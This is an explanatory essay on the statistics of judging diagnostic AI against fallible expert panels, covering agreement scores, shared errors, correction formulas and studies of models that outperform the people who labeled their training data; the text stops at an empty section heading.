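# Can an AI be shown to outperform the expert panel that defines its reference standard?

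## How expert panels set the standard, and what "better than experts" can mean

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) systems take medical data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the skin, and return a judgment about the patient's condition. Researchers test such a system by running it on a set of cases and counting how often its answers match the reference standard, which is the set of answers they have already fixed for those cases. These answers sometimes come from a biopsy or a later operation, but often they come from a panel of clinicians who look at the images and whose combined judgment the researchers treat as the truth. A panel works well enough for testing whether a system can do what clinicians do, but it becomes awkward when developers claim that the system does better than clinicians, because the reference standard is itself the judgment of clinicians.

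*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) includes a chest radiograph that three radiologists read for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Two marked it absent and one marked it present. By majority vote, meaning the answer that more than half of the panel gave independently, the heart is normal, and an AI system that flags cardiomegaly has made an error. The dissenter then measured the width of the heart against the width of the chest, and the other two changed their minds. After this adjudication (a further review, often by discussion, that settles disagreements among experts), the same AI output counts as correct. In another image from the paper, some readers saw a pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, and others did not. Two separate panels discussed the image, and one concluded that a pneumothorax was present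 while the other concluded that it was absent.

With more than two possible answers, there may be no majority. In SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs, each dermatologist ranks up to three diagnoses, and the dataset's makers combine the rankings into a consensus by adding up weights of one, a half and a third. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) found that one dermatologist's first choice matched the top consensus diagnosis of the other two in only 28.6% of comparisons, on 78 cases that were harder than the collection's average. Researchers still usually collapse such disagreement into a single "ground truth" label (*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, 2025).

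### Accuracy and agreement on one table

One small table can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its figures come from a worked example with 220 patients in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Here an AI system replaces the new test in that example.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
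|---|---|---|
| AI answers "present" | 44 | 1 |
| AI answers "absent" | 7 | 168 |

Suppose first that the columns record each patient's actual condition. The system flags 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the 169 who don't, a specificity of 99.4%. True accuracy is the share of all cases in which an answer matches the patient's actual condition, whether or not anyone can observe that condition. The system's true accuracy is 212 of 220, or 96.4%.

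If the columns instead record a panel's majority vote, the arithmetic and percentages stay the same, but 96.4% becomes an agreement score, the share of cases in which the system's answer matches the panel's. The table no longer shows true accuracy. If the panel was right about all 220 patients, the system made eight mistakes. But the table would look the same if the seven patients in the lower left cell were in fact healthy and the panel was right about everyone else, in which case the system made one mistake and the panel made seven. More generally, according to the FDA guidance, agreement can be poor because the new test is better than the method it is compared with or because it is worse, and no statistical treatment of the comparison can determine which.

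The agency therefore recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" in place of sensitivity and specificity for comparisons with anything less than a reference standard. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), three researchers at Google Health, applied this advice to medical AI in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. They accept as a reference standard either a gold standard that the field widely agrees on or, where none exists, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. They argue that researchers who use a weaker comparison should report agreement with a comparative method instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

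The difficulty is deciding which panels qualify as reference standards. According to the FDA, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, that depends on "opinion and practice within the medical, laboratory, and regulatory community". A panel can therefore qualify because the field accepts it, even if no one has measured how often it is wrong, and a study that uses it may properly report "sensitivity". Careful wording keeps the weakest comparisons from being presented as measures of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often the panel itself is wrong.

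Sensitivity is the share of disease cases a test detects, and the reference standard determines which patients count as cases. In a meta-analysis of AI for diseases of the digestive tract, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* (2022), pooled sensitivity was 90.5% in studies that used expert diagnosis as the reference and 79.8% in studies that used histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. These figures measure different things, and the gap between them may be noise, because the confidence interval on the histopathology figure runs from 38.2% to 96.2% and the two groups of studies tested different systems on different patients.

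### Why researchers use panels, and how much voting helps

Researchers use panels mostly because they have nothing better. Biopsies are invasive, and few doctors would order one for a patient who looks healthy. For chest radiographs, according to Duggan and colleagues, a reading of the radiograph is often the only viable source of labels. Human readings are also a common reference in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI for an inflammatory disease around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the system received, and only eight had a reference independent of that image. The search was not systematic, so these proportions may not hold for dental AI in general.

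If the labels must come from people, several people are better than one, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose three readers each answer a two-choice question correctly in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. With five such readers, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

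Independence does nearly all the work in that calculation, and people who look at the same picture do not have it. They make shared errors, mistakes that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A lesion that leaves no trace on the X-ray will mislead all of them. To see what this costs, keep every reader at 80%, let some cases fool the whole panel together, and leave the remaining errors independent:

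| Share of each reader's errors that everyone makes | One reader | Majority of three | Majority of five | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Half | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 80% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 85% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When three quarters of errors are common to all readers, a panel of three is about four percentage points more accurate than a single reader, and adding two more readers gains less than one point. If the readers' errors were independent, the panel of three would gain almost ten points. Voting can also lower accuracy. On an image that only 40% of radiologists would read correctly, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

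How often real experts make the same mistake is hard to measure, but a study of skin lesions gives some idea. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural network designs on a public set of magnified skin images and selected images that all five misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then read 190 of these images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. The researchers measured agreement between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the ones the networks had misclassified.

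Wrong labels may explain part of that collapse. The images that every network "misclassifies" probably include some that were labeled wrongly, and dermatologists who diagnosed those correctly would disagree with the label. Wrong labels cannot explain all of it, though, because the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (0.275 against 0.456, on a version of kappa for several raters), some of which were blurred.

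Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, grouped skin cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed. On clinicians' photographs, when the panel was unanimous, dermatologists included the reference diagnosis in their top three in 91.5% of cases, and the AI system did so in 81.6%. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 61.6% and 63.0%. The system therefore matched the dermatologists only where the panel was split, which is also where the panel's label is least trustworthy. On patients' own photographs, the system did worse than the dermatologists at every level of panel agreement.

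### How far two panels reproduce each other's labels

Duggan and colleagues measured how much a panel's labels depend on who sits on it. They took 1,100 frontal chest radiographs from five hospitals in India, about half chosen because the clinical report suggested an abnormality, and recruited nine board-certified radiologists in two separate groups. Three radiologists from each group read every image for six findings. Each trio then discussed its disagreements anonymously online for up to two rounds and settled any that remained by majority vote.

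The researchers compared the two groups at each stage with Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. They also tried an "any reader" rule, which marks a finding as present if at least one of the three readers reported it.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any reader | Two panels, after discussion |
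|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting made the labels more reproducible for all six findings. A low alpha can exaggerate disagreement when most images are negative for a given finding, as they were here. Even when alpha was near 0.3, raw agreement was above 70%. Still, equally qualified panels reached different majority votes on edema or nodules often enough to change an AI system's score.

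The effect of discussion depended on why the readers had disagreed. With fractures, it was mostly because only one radiologist had spotted a subtle break, which the others accepted once it was pointed out. In the first panel, every contested fracture ended as "present", so a simple majority vote would have missed the fractures that only one reader had seen. With edema, readers disagreed about the threshold, for instance whether faint changes in the lung count as mild edema or as normal. Discussion helped, but the two panels remained far apart. For nodules, discussion slightly lowered agreement because the second panel more often chose a "hedge" option that the analysis counted as "present".

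Two rounds resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels, but the second panel still reported 50 to 66 more cases each of opacity, edema and nodule than the first. Three people may talk until they agree and still reach different conclusions from another panel of three.

All these figures measure reproducibility. If two panels disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both may be reading the same uninformative image. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans or other cross-sectional images to check the labels against. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a dental study of 67 teeth from cadavers in which a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions confirmed by histopathology, while a three-dimensional X-ray scan revealed 89%. Careful dentists who saw only the single X-rays could produce highly reproducible labels that were wrong for most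 of the diseased teeth.

### Four claims behind "outperforms experts"

The phrase can express at least four claims about true accuracy, and they are not equally hard to establish.

The most modest claim is that a system is better than the average clinician in the comparison group. *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray interpretation* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) is a typical example. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a reader or system rates a random case with a finding above a random case without it. Radiologists working unaided averaged 0.713 across all findings, and the model alone reached 0.957. The model was significantly more accurate on 117 of 124 findings. The company Annalise.ai funded the study. The difference is large, but the average doesn't show how the model compares with the best radiologist in the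 group, or with what several of them would have concluded together.

A claim to be better than every individual reader is stronger than a claim to be better than their average. If three readers have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, a system at 85% is better than their average but worse than the best of them. The stronger claim also depends on who took part, since a group of six may not include an outstanding reader where a group of sixty would.

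Another possible claim is that the system is better than the panel's combined answer. A system that is right 85% of the time would beat each of three independent readers at 80% but lose to their majority vote, which is right 89.6% of the time. If two of the independent readers were at 60% and the third at 90%, the majority would be right only 79.2% of the time, so the same system would beat the panel but lose to its best member. A score for agreement with the panel cannot support this claim, because the panel agrees with itself on every case and no system can score higher. Such a score also favours individual clinicians who sat on the panel over those who did not, because their own votes helped to determine the answers.

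The most ambitious claim is that a system is better than experts who have full information. The radiologists in the study by Duggan and colleagues saw one frontal image and no medical history, which is not how anyone practises medicine. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD activity* (2026) shows what a fuller comparison involves, in this case for wet macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Graders judged each eye from the current retinal scan, then with earlier scans added, then with the medical records as well. Senior graders' adjudicated decisions were the reference standard. Clinicians' routine decisions matched the full-information version of that standard in 93.2% of cases, and the AI system's accuracy against the adjudicated standard was 85.5%. Clinicians restricted to the current scan might have scored lower, and beating them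 would have supported a much weaker claim. Even the full-information standard consists of senior graders' judgments, so a system that was right where they were wrong would have been marked wrong.

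## The arithmetic of scoring against a fallible panel

A little arithmetic shows how much a panel's mistakes cost a good system, and when they make a worse one look better.

Consider a yes/no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. A system's answer matches the panel's if both are right or if both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. Suppose that the errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to fail on patients the panel misjudged than on anyone else. Then:

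agreement score = (system's accuracy × panel's accuracy) + (system's error rate × panel's error rate)

If the panel is right about 90% of patients, a perfect system scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 90%. A system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. No system whose errors are independent of the panel's can score above the panel's own accuracy. Differences between systems also shrink, because each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. It would add only 0.2 points if the panel were right 60% of the time.

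The ceiling disappears once the errors are no longer independent. A system that reproduces every answer the panel gives, mistakes included, scores 100% with a true accuracy of 90%. A more general formula covers this case and everything in between:

agreement score = 1 − system's error rate − panel's error rate + 2 × share of cases that both get wrong

Here are six systems scored against the same 90% accurate panel:

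| System | True accuracy | Cases both get wrong | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Repeats half of the panel's errors | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Repeats four fifths of the panel's errors | 88% | 8% | 94% |
| Copies the panel | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The least accurate system in the table, with a true accuracy of 88%, scores four points higher than the perfect one. Under the formula, a score overstates a system's true accuracy when the system repeats more than half of the panel's errors, and understates it when the system repeats fewer than half.

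### Sensitivity when the disease is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure when few patients are ill, because a system can be highly accurate by calling everyone healthy. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity, which a panel's errors can distort far more than they distort accuracy. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a prevalence of 5%, and that the panel has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%.

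| | Panel answers "present" | Panel answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present (500) | 425 | 75 |
| Disease absent (9,500) | 475 | 9,025 |

A perfect detector flags the 500 patients who are ill and nobody else. But the panel has labeled 900 patients as ill, and the detector flags only 425 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 47.2%. Its measured specificity is 9,025 out of 9,100, or 99.2%. The measured sensitivity is low because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so even with a specificity of 95%, the panel raises more false alarms than it makes correct detections.

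A second detector that is exactly as good as the panel, and whose errors are independent of the panel's, would have a measured sensitivity of 42.8%. Its true sensitivity is 15 points below the perfect detector's, but the measured gap is less than five points.

These figures also depend on the proportion of patients in the test set who are ill. If half were ill, the same perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of 94.4% and a measured specificity of 86.4% against the same panel. Researchers often add disease cases to a test set to have enough to count, which can double a system's measured sensitivity without any change to the system or the panel.

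Errors in the reference standard are most likely to make a good test fail when the performance requirement is strict. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated trials in which the comparison method misclassified patients at random. When it misclassified 5% of patients, a trial that required 99% sensitivity had a more than 99.999% chance of rejecting a perfect test.

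They also looked at a real trial of a laboratory test for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which three clinicians judged each of 447 patients from case reports. The test's area under the curve was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom all three clinicians and the patient's own hospital agreed. It was 0.852 for the 410 patients with a majority diagnosis, and 0.818 when the researchers forced a diagnosis for everyone. Adding random errors to the labels of the first group produced similar falls, to 0.839 and 0.815. These results are consistent with wrong labels lowering the score but don't prove it, because patients on whom the clinicians disagree may also be harder for the test to classify.

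### Why AI systems tend to share the panel's errors

The mistakes in those simulations were random. McHugh and colleagues distinguish such noise from bias, where the comparison method errs in the same direction on the same kind of patient. A new test with the same bias gets an inflated score, which McHugh and colleagues describe as rare. That may be true of a laboratory test that measures something the clinicians never see, but it is much less likely to be true of AI systems trained on clinicians' labels.

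Training adjusts a system until it predicts the label an expert would give. If radiologists habitually read faint edema as normal, they will label it normal in the training data, and a system that learns from those labels well will do the same. A test panel with the same habit will then count the answer as correct. Nothing in the image predicts a random slip, so a system cannot learn such slips as a rule. This is why a system trained on flawed labels can sometimes be more accurate than those labels. The system is therefore most likely to pick up the experts' habitual errors, which a larger panel doesn't remove.

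A worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how large the effect can be. The reference test detects only half of all true cases and produces no false positives, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the measured sensitivity is also 80%, because the cases the reference detects are a representative sample of all cases. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%. The reference then also misses most of the cases that the new test misses, so those cases are left out of the sensitivity calculation.

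### Correcting for the panel's error rates

If researchers know how often the panel is wrong, and the errors are independent, they can run the calculation backward:

true accuracy = (agreement score − panel's error rate) ÷ (2 × panel's accuracy − 1)

A score of 86% against the 90% accurate panel gives (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 95%, which is the right answer. Similar formulas exist for sensitivity and specificity. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives a set that starts by recovering the true number of sick patients. In the rare-disease example, the panel labeled 900 patients as ill. Subtracting 5% of all 10,000 patients leaves 400, and dividing by 0.8 (the panel's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus one) gives the correct figure of 500. The detector also flagged 500 patients. Multiplying that number by the panel's specificity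 gives 475, and subtracting the 75 flagged patients that the panel had cleared leaves 400. Dividing this by the 400 from the first calculation gives the detector a corrected sensitivity of 100%.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues tested two corrections on simulated data in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021). The 1981 correction used in the last calculation recovered the true values when errors were independent, whether the new test was better or worse than the reference. The other did worse than no correction. In a real study that tested anal cell samples for precancerous changes, with biopsy as the reference, the uncorrected sensitivity was 65%. The 1981 correction raised it to 89%, and the other lowered it to 50%.

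When the disease is rare, a small error in the panel's assumed specificity can greatly distort even the better formula's result. In the rare-disease example, the panel's true specificity is 95%. If researchers assumed it was 96%, the perfect detector's corrected sensitivity would be 81%, and if they assumed 94%, it would be 132%. Real data can also produce impossible values. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied the formula to a study of tooth decay in which the reference was a dentist's visual inspection. The formula gave a fluorescence camera a sensitivity of 109% for deep decay, which was rare, and put the share of teeth with early decay, which was very common, at 120%.

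Researchers can at least tell that an impossible value is wrong, but shared errors can produce a wrong value that looks plausible. In the first table, the system that is 90% accurate and repeats half of the panel's errors scores 90%. The correction gives (0.90 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 100%, so a system that is no better than the panel appears to be perfect. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, both corrections failed unless the correlation between errors was close to zero.

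The error rates are also hard to find. In their review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) noted that accurate figures for the reference are often unavailable. To measure how often a panel is wrong, researchers have to establish the true condition of a representative group of patients, and if they can do that, they can score the AI system against the truth directly. They therefore borrow rates from elsewhere, as in the anal cancer study, where the error rates for the biopsies came from research on cervical biopsies. Borrowing is risky for panels of readers, because the two panels that Duggan and colleagues compared differed on some findings by several times the error that ruined the correction above.

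Some researchers estimate the panel's unreliability from how often its members disagree. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* does this with kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for cases where both the new test and the reference depend on experts' interpretations. But a mistake that every expert makes doesn't lower kappa, so a correction based on kappa doesn't remove it. Latent class models treat the true condition as unobserved and estimate error rates from the pattern of several experts' answers, but they also need assumptions about shared errors.

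### What can be concluded without assuming independence

A more cautious approach is to drop the assumption of independence and calculate the range of possible true accuracies. Suppose a system scores 92% against a panel known to be 90% accurate. They disagree on 8% of cases, and because the question is yes/no, exactly one of them is right each time. If the system is right in all of those cases, it avoids eight of the panel's ten percentage points of error, and its true accuracy is 98%. If the panel is right in all of them, the system shares all the panel's errors and adds eight percentage points of its own, so its true accuracy is 82%.

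Whatever the score, the system is more accurate than the panel only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements, and the score doesn't show which of them was right. Together, an agreement score and the panel's overall accuracy can therefore never prove that a system is better than its panel, though they can prove that it is worse. If the system scored below 80% against this panel, it would be less accurate even if it were right every time the panel was wrong, because the panel's errors would account for less than half of the disagreements.

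For sensitivity and specificity, *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018) gives bounds that hold when the reference's error rates are known, and reports that they are sometimes tight enough to be useful and sometimes very wide. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) narrows them to the smallest range that the data allow. In the rare-disease example, the bounds are too wide to be useful. The perfect detector flagged 425 patients whom the panel called ill and 75 whom it called healthy. But the panel also called 475 healthy patients ill, so a detector with a true sensitivity of zero could produce the same counts by flagging 425 of them and 75 patients whom the panel correctly called healthy. Nobody expects a real system to behave like that, but the counts alone can't rule it out. Doing so requires some knowledge of how the system's errors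 relate to the panel's.

### Reporting results by how much the experts agree

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from disagreement among experts. If three in five experts back the majority answer on a case, another expert with similar training has a 60% chance of matching it. Over 100 such cases, that expert's expected score is 60%, and the chance of reaching 80% is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten experts agree on each case, the expected score is 90%, and the expert is almost certain to reach 80%. Coin flipping would score 50% on average in both situations. The expert therefore leads the coin by 40 points on the cases with high agreement but only 10 on the contested ones, so a test set with many contested cases can make a weak system look like an expert.

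They tested this on 500 chest radiographs from a public collection called CheXpert. The majority vote of five radiologists was the reference standard, and three other radiologists were the human comparison. The AI systems were general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 3 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which received a one-sentence question about each finding. The study mainly reports F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the panel's positives a reader finds, and how many of the reader's positives the panel confirms. The results for Gemini 3 on two findings were:

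| Finding and panel vote | Images | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | Agreement, radiologists | Agreement, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| Support devices, 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| Support devices, unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| Cardiomegaly, 3 to 2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Cardiomegaly, 4 to 1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
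| Cardiomegaly, unanimous | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |

The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is convincing. The model appears to do as well as a radiologist on images where the panel disagreed, but far worse on images where the panel was unanimous. The unanimous images are numerous and almost evenly divided between positive and negative.

Cardiomegaly is the study's most striking case. The model's F1 was only 0.02 below the radiologists' over all 500 images and 0.35 below on those where the panel was unanimous. But the panel agreed unanimously that the heart was enlarged in only about six images. The model found four of them and raised about 13 false alarms among the other 156 unanimous images. On plain agreement, it trailed the radiologists by seven points on the unanimous images, the same gap as on images with a 4 to 1 vote.

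The study also includes an analysis of about 200,000 mammography screenings in Germany, which is less informative about human readers because no independent reader was available. Elangovan and colleagues instead drew the "human" answers at random from the labels that had set the reference standard, so the human score on unanimous cases is automatically 100%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%, and give more weight to performance on high-agreement cases. The 80% threshold has weak support. They justify it with a 2% chance that a coin-flipper reaches 80% on 30 cases, but the binomial formula gives about 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of reaching 70%. A score above 80% is also not reassuring when the disease is rare. In the example with 10,000 patients, a system that called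 everyone healthy would agree with the panel in 91% of cases.

Reporting results by level of agreement exposes weak systems well. When a model misses a pacemaker that five radiologists all saw, the model is almost certainly wrong. The method is much less useful for showing that a system is better than the experts. Suppose a typical reader and an AI system are both right on 99% of easy cases, but on hard cases the reader is right 60% of the time and the system 90%. A panel of three such readers with independent errors is right on about 65% of the hard cases. Scored against that panel, the system gets 62% on the hard cases and an outside reader gets 53%, so the system's true lead of 30 points shrinks to nine. On the easy cases the two tie, because there is almost no room to be better.

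A researcher who followed the recommendation would trust the tie and discount the lead. Elangovan and colleagues argue that models can outscore humans on contested cases through chance variation in the labels. Chance is a plausible explanation for a lead on 50 images, but not for a nine-point lead on a thousand. Even a reliable lead would be ambiguous, because a system can also get one by predicting the majority opinion better than a single radiologist does. On the 76 images where the panel split 3 to 2 over edema, Gemini 3 matched the majority 75% of the time and the radiologists 60%. Answering "no edema" every time would have scored about 64%.

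The high-agreement group can also include cases that all the experts got wrong. A system that gets such a case right loses a point in the group that the recommendation weights most heavily.

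## Experiments on models trained with flawed labels

Many diagnostic AI systems learn from clinicians' labels, so a claim that a system is better than its panel partly depends on whether a model can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. Researchers have studied this in settings where the right answers are known, by training a model on labels that contain mistakes and testing it against the correct ones.

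A model can outperform the reader who labelled its training data when the reader's mistakes are random. For example, a reader might label 100 chest radiographs that all show an enlarged heart and get 80 right. If the 20 mistakes are random slips, nothing in the images separates them from the other 80. A model that can't memorise every label has to give the same answer to images that look alike, and "enlarged" fits the labels best. The model therefore labels all 100 images correctly, 20 more than the reader.

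Now suppose the reader's mistakes are all on the 20 patients who were X-rayed lying down. A heart looks bigger in that position, and this reader always discounts the enlargement too much. The position is visible in the image, so the rule that fits the labels best is "enlarged, unless the patient was lying down". A model that learns this rule is right 80% of the time, the same as the reader, and more labels from that reader would only reinforce the rule.

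Averaging can also make the model less accurate than the reader. If the reader had misjudged only 12 of the 20 patients who were lying down, the reader would be right in 88% of cases. But "normal" would still be the more common label for that position, so the model would misjudge all 20 and be right in 80% of cases.

### Clinicians and models of clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) summarizes the book as finding that the formulas predicted better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that no more than 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician. However, the formulas were fitted to real outcomes, so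 their success doesn't show that a model trained only on clinicians' judgments could outperform them.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether models trained on experts' judgments could be more accurate than the experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then measured how well the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions correlated with the actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

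| | Psychologists' ratings | Formulas fitted to those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All 29 combined | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The formula modeling a psychologist's judgments outperformed that psychologist in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons. He attributes this to people getting tired or distracted and rating the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always produces the same rating from the same scores. He also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will weight it wrongly too.

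The combined rating of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than the average formula. Fitting a formula to the combined rating didn't make it more accurate, because pooling had already canceled most of the inconsistency. A model trained on one expert's ratings can therefore be more accurate than that expert but less accurate than the expert's whole panel.

The answer key in this study was itself a set of diagnoses from hospitals and clinics. Some of the formulas' advantage may have come from their simple form, which suits this kind of prediction, rather than from correcting errors in the psychologists' ratings. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights outperformed real judges.

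### Wrong digits and disputed retinas

Experimenters can run a cleaner test by introducing the label errors themselves. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used a public collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. When trained on correct labels, their network misread 1.01% of the test digits. They then gave each training label a 50% chance of being replaced by one of the nine wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so the network never saw two different labels for the same image. Its error rate on correctly labeled test digits rose only to 2.29%. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, it was 8.23%.

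The network can succeed with these labels because the errors are spread over nine digits. Among images of a seven, 20% carry the label "seven" and each wrong digit accounts for about 9%, so the right answer remains the most common one. On a yes/no question, labels that were wrong 80% of the time would teach the network to give the wrong answer. Random errors also make labels less useful, since Guan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 correct labels to match the result from the full training set with 80% of its labels wrong.

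Guan and colleagues' paper is mainly about diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs. The training set had 126,522 images, most of them graded by only a few doctors. Two doctors gave an image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. The usual approach is to train a network on the average of the grades. Guan and colleagues instead trained a network to predict each doctor's grade, with a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for everyone else. They then combined the 31 predictions.

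The error rate fell from 23.83% for the usual approach to 21.86% with a plain average of the predicted opinions, and to 20.58% when the network learned how much weight to give each doctor. An "error" here is a disagreement with three retina specialists who had discussed each disputed image until they agreed. So, unlike the digit experiment, which shows that a network can be more accurate than its teacher, the retinal experiment shows only that one network agrees with a panel more often than another does.

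The weighting wouldn't remove a shared mistake either. The network learned the weights by using some doctors' predicted opinions to predict the actual grades of others, so a doctor would lose no weight for a mistake that everyone else also makes. Training could average out the noise from a doctor who changes the grade 29.3% of the time, but the figures on repeat grading don't reveal a mistake that a doctor makes both times, because matching grades count as consistent.

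### Chess models that beat their teachers

The result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves, so it can serve as an answer key. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of online games. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another, and up to 1500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, with no information about which moves were good. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

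The models trained on games from the 1000 and 1300 groups reached ratings of about 1500, well above those of any player in their training data. The model trained on the 1500 group did not surpass the players in its data.

Success depended on how the model chose its moves. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are split evenly among ten different blunders. A model that picks each move as often as the players do will blunder 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move will never blunder there. A setting called temperature controls this choice, and a temperature near zero amounts to taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealized setting, a model that reproduces the players' mixture of moves can't do better than the best player, but a model at low temperature can. The proof covers both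 a single expert who makes random mistakes and a group whose members are each expert in some situations and guess in the others.

By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player. But in a position where most of them make the same mistake, the vote would select that move every time.

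Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. They found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. With only three models, other explanations are possible. The first two models also stopped at around 1500, so the network may have been too small to learn to play better. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

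Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mechanism skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, where a model relies on different experts for different questions, and skill generalization, where it combines what separate experts know to answer questions that none of them could. They used simulated experts with different areas of knowledge and found that several kinds of diversity among them helped models outperform them.

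### Weak-to-strong generalization

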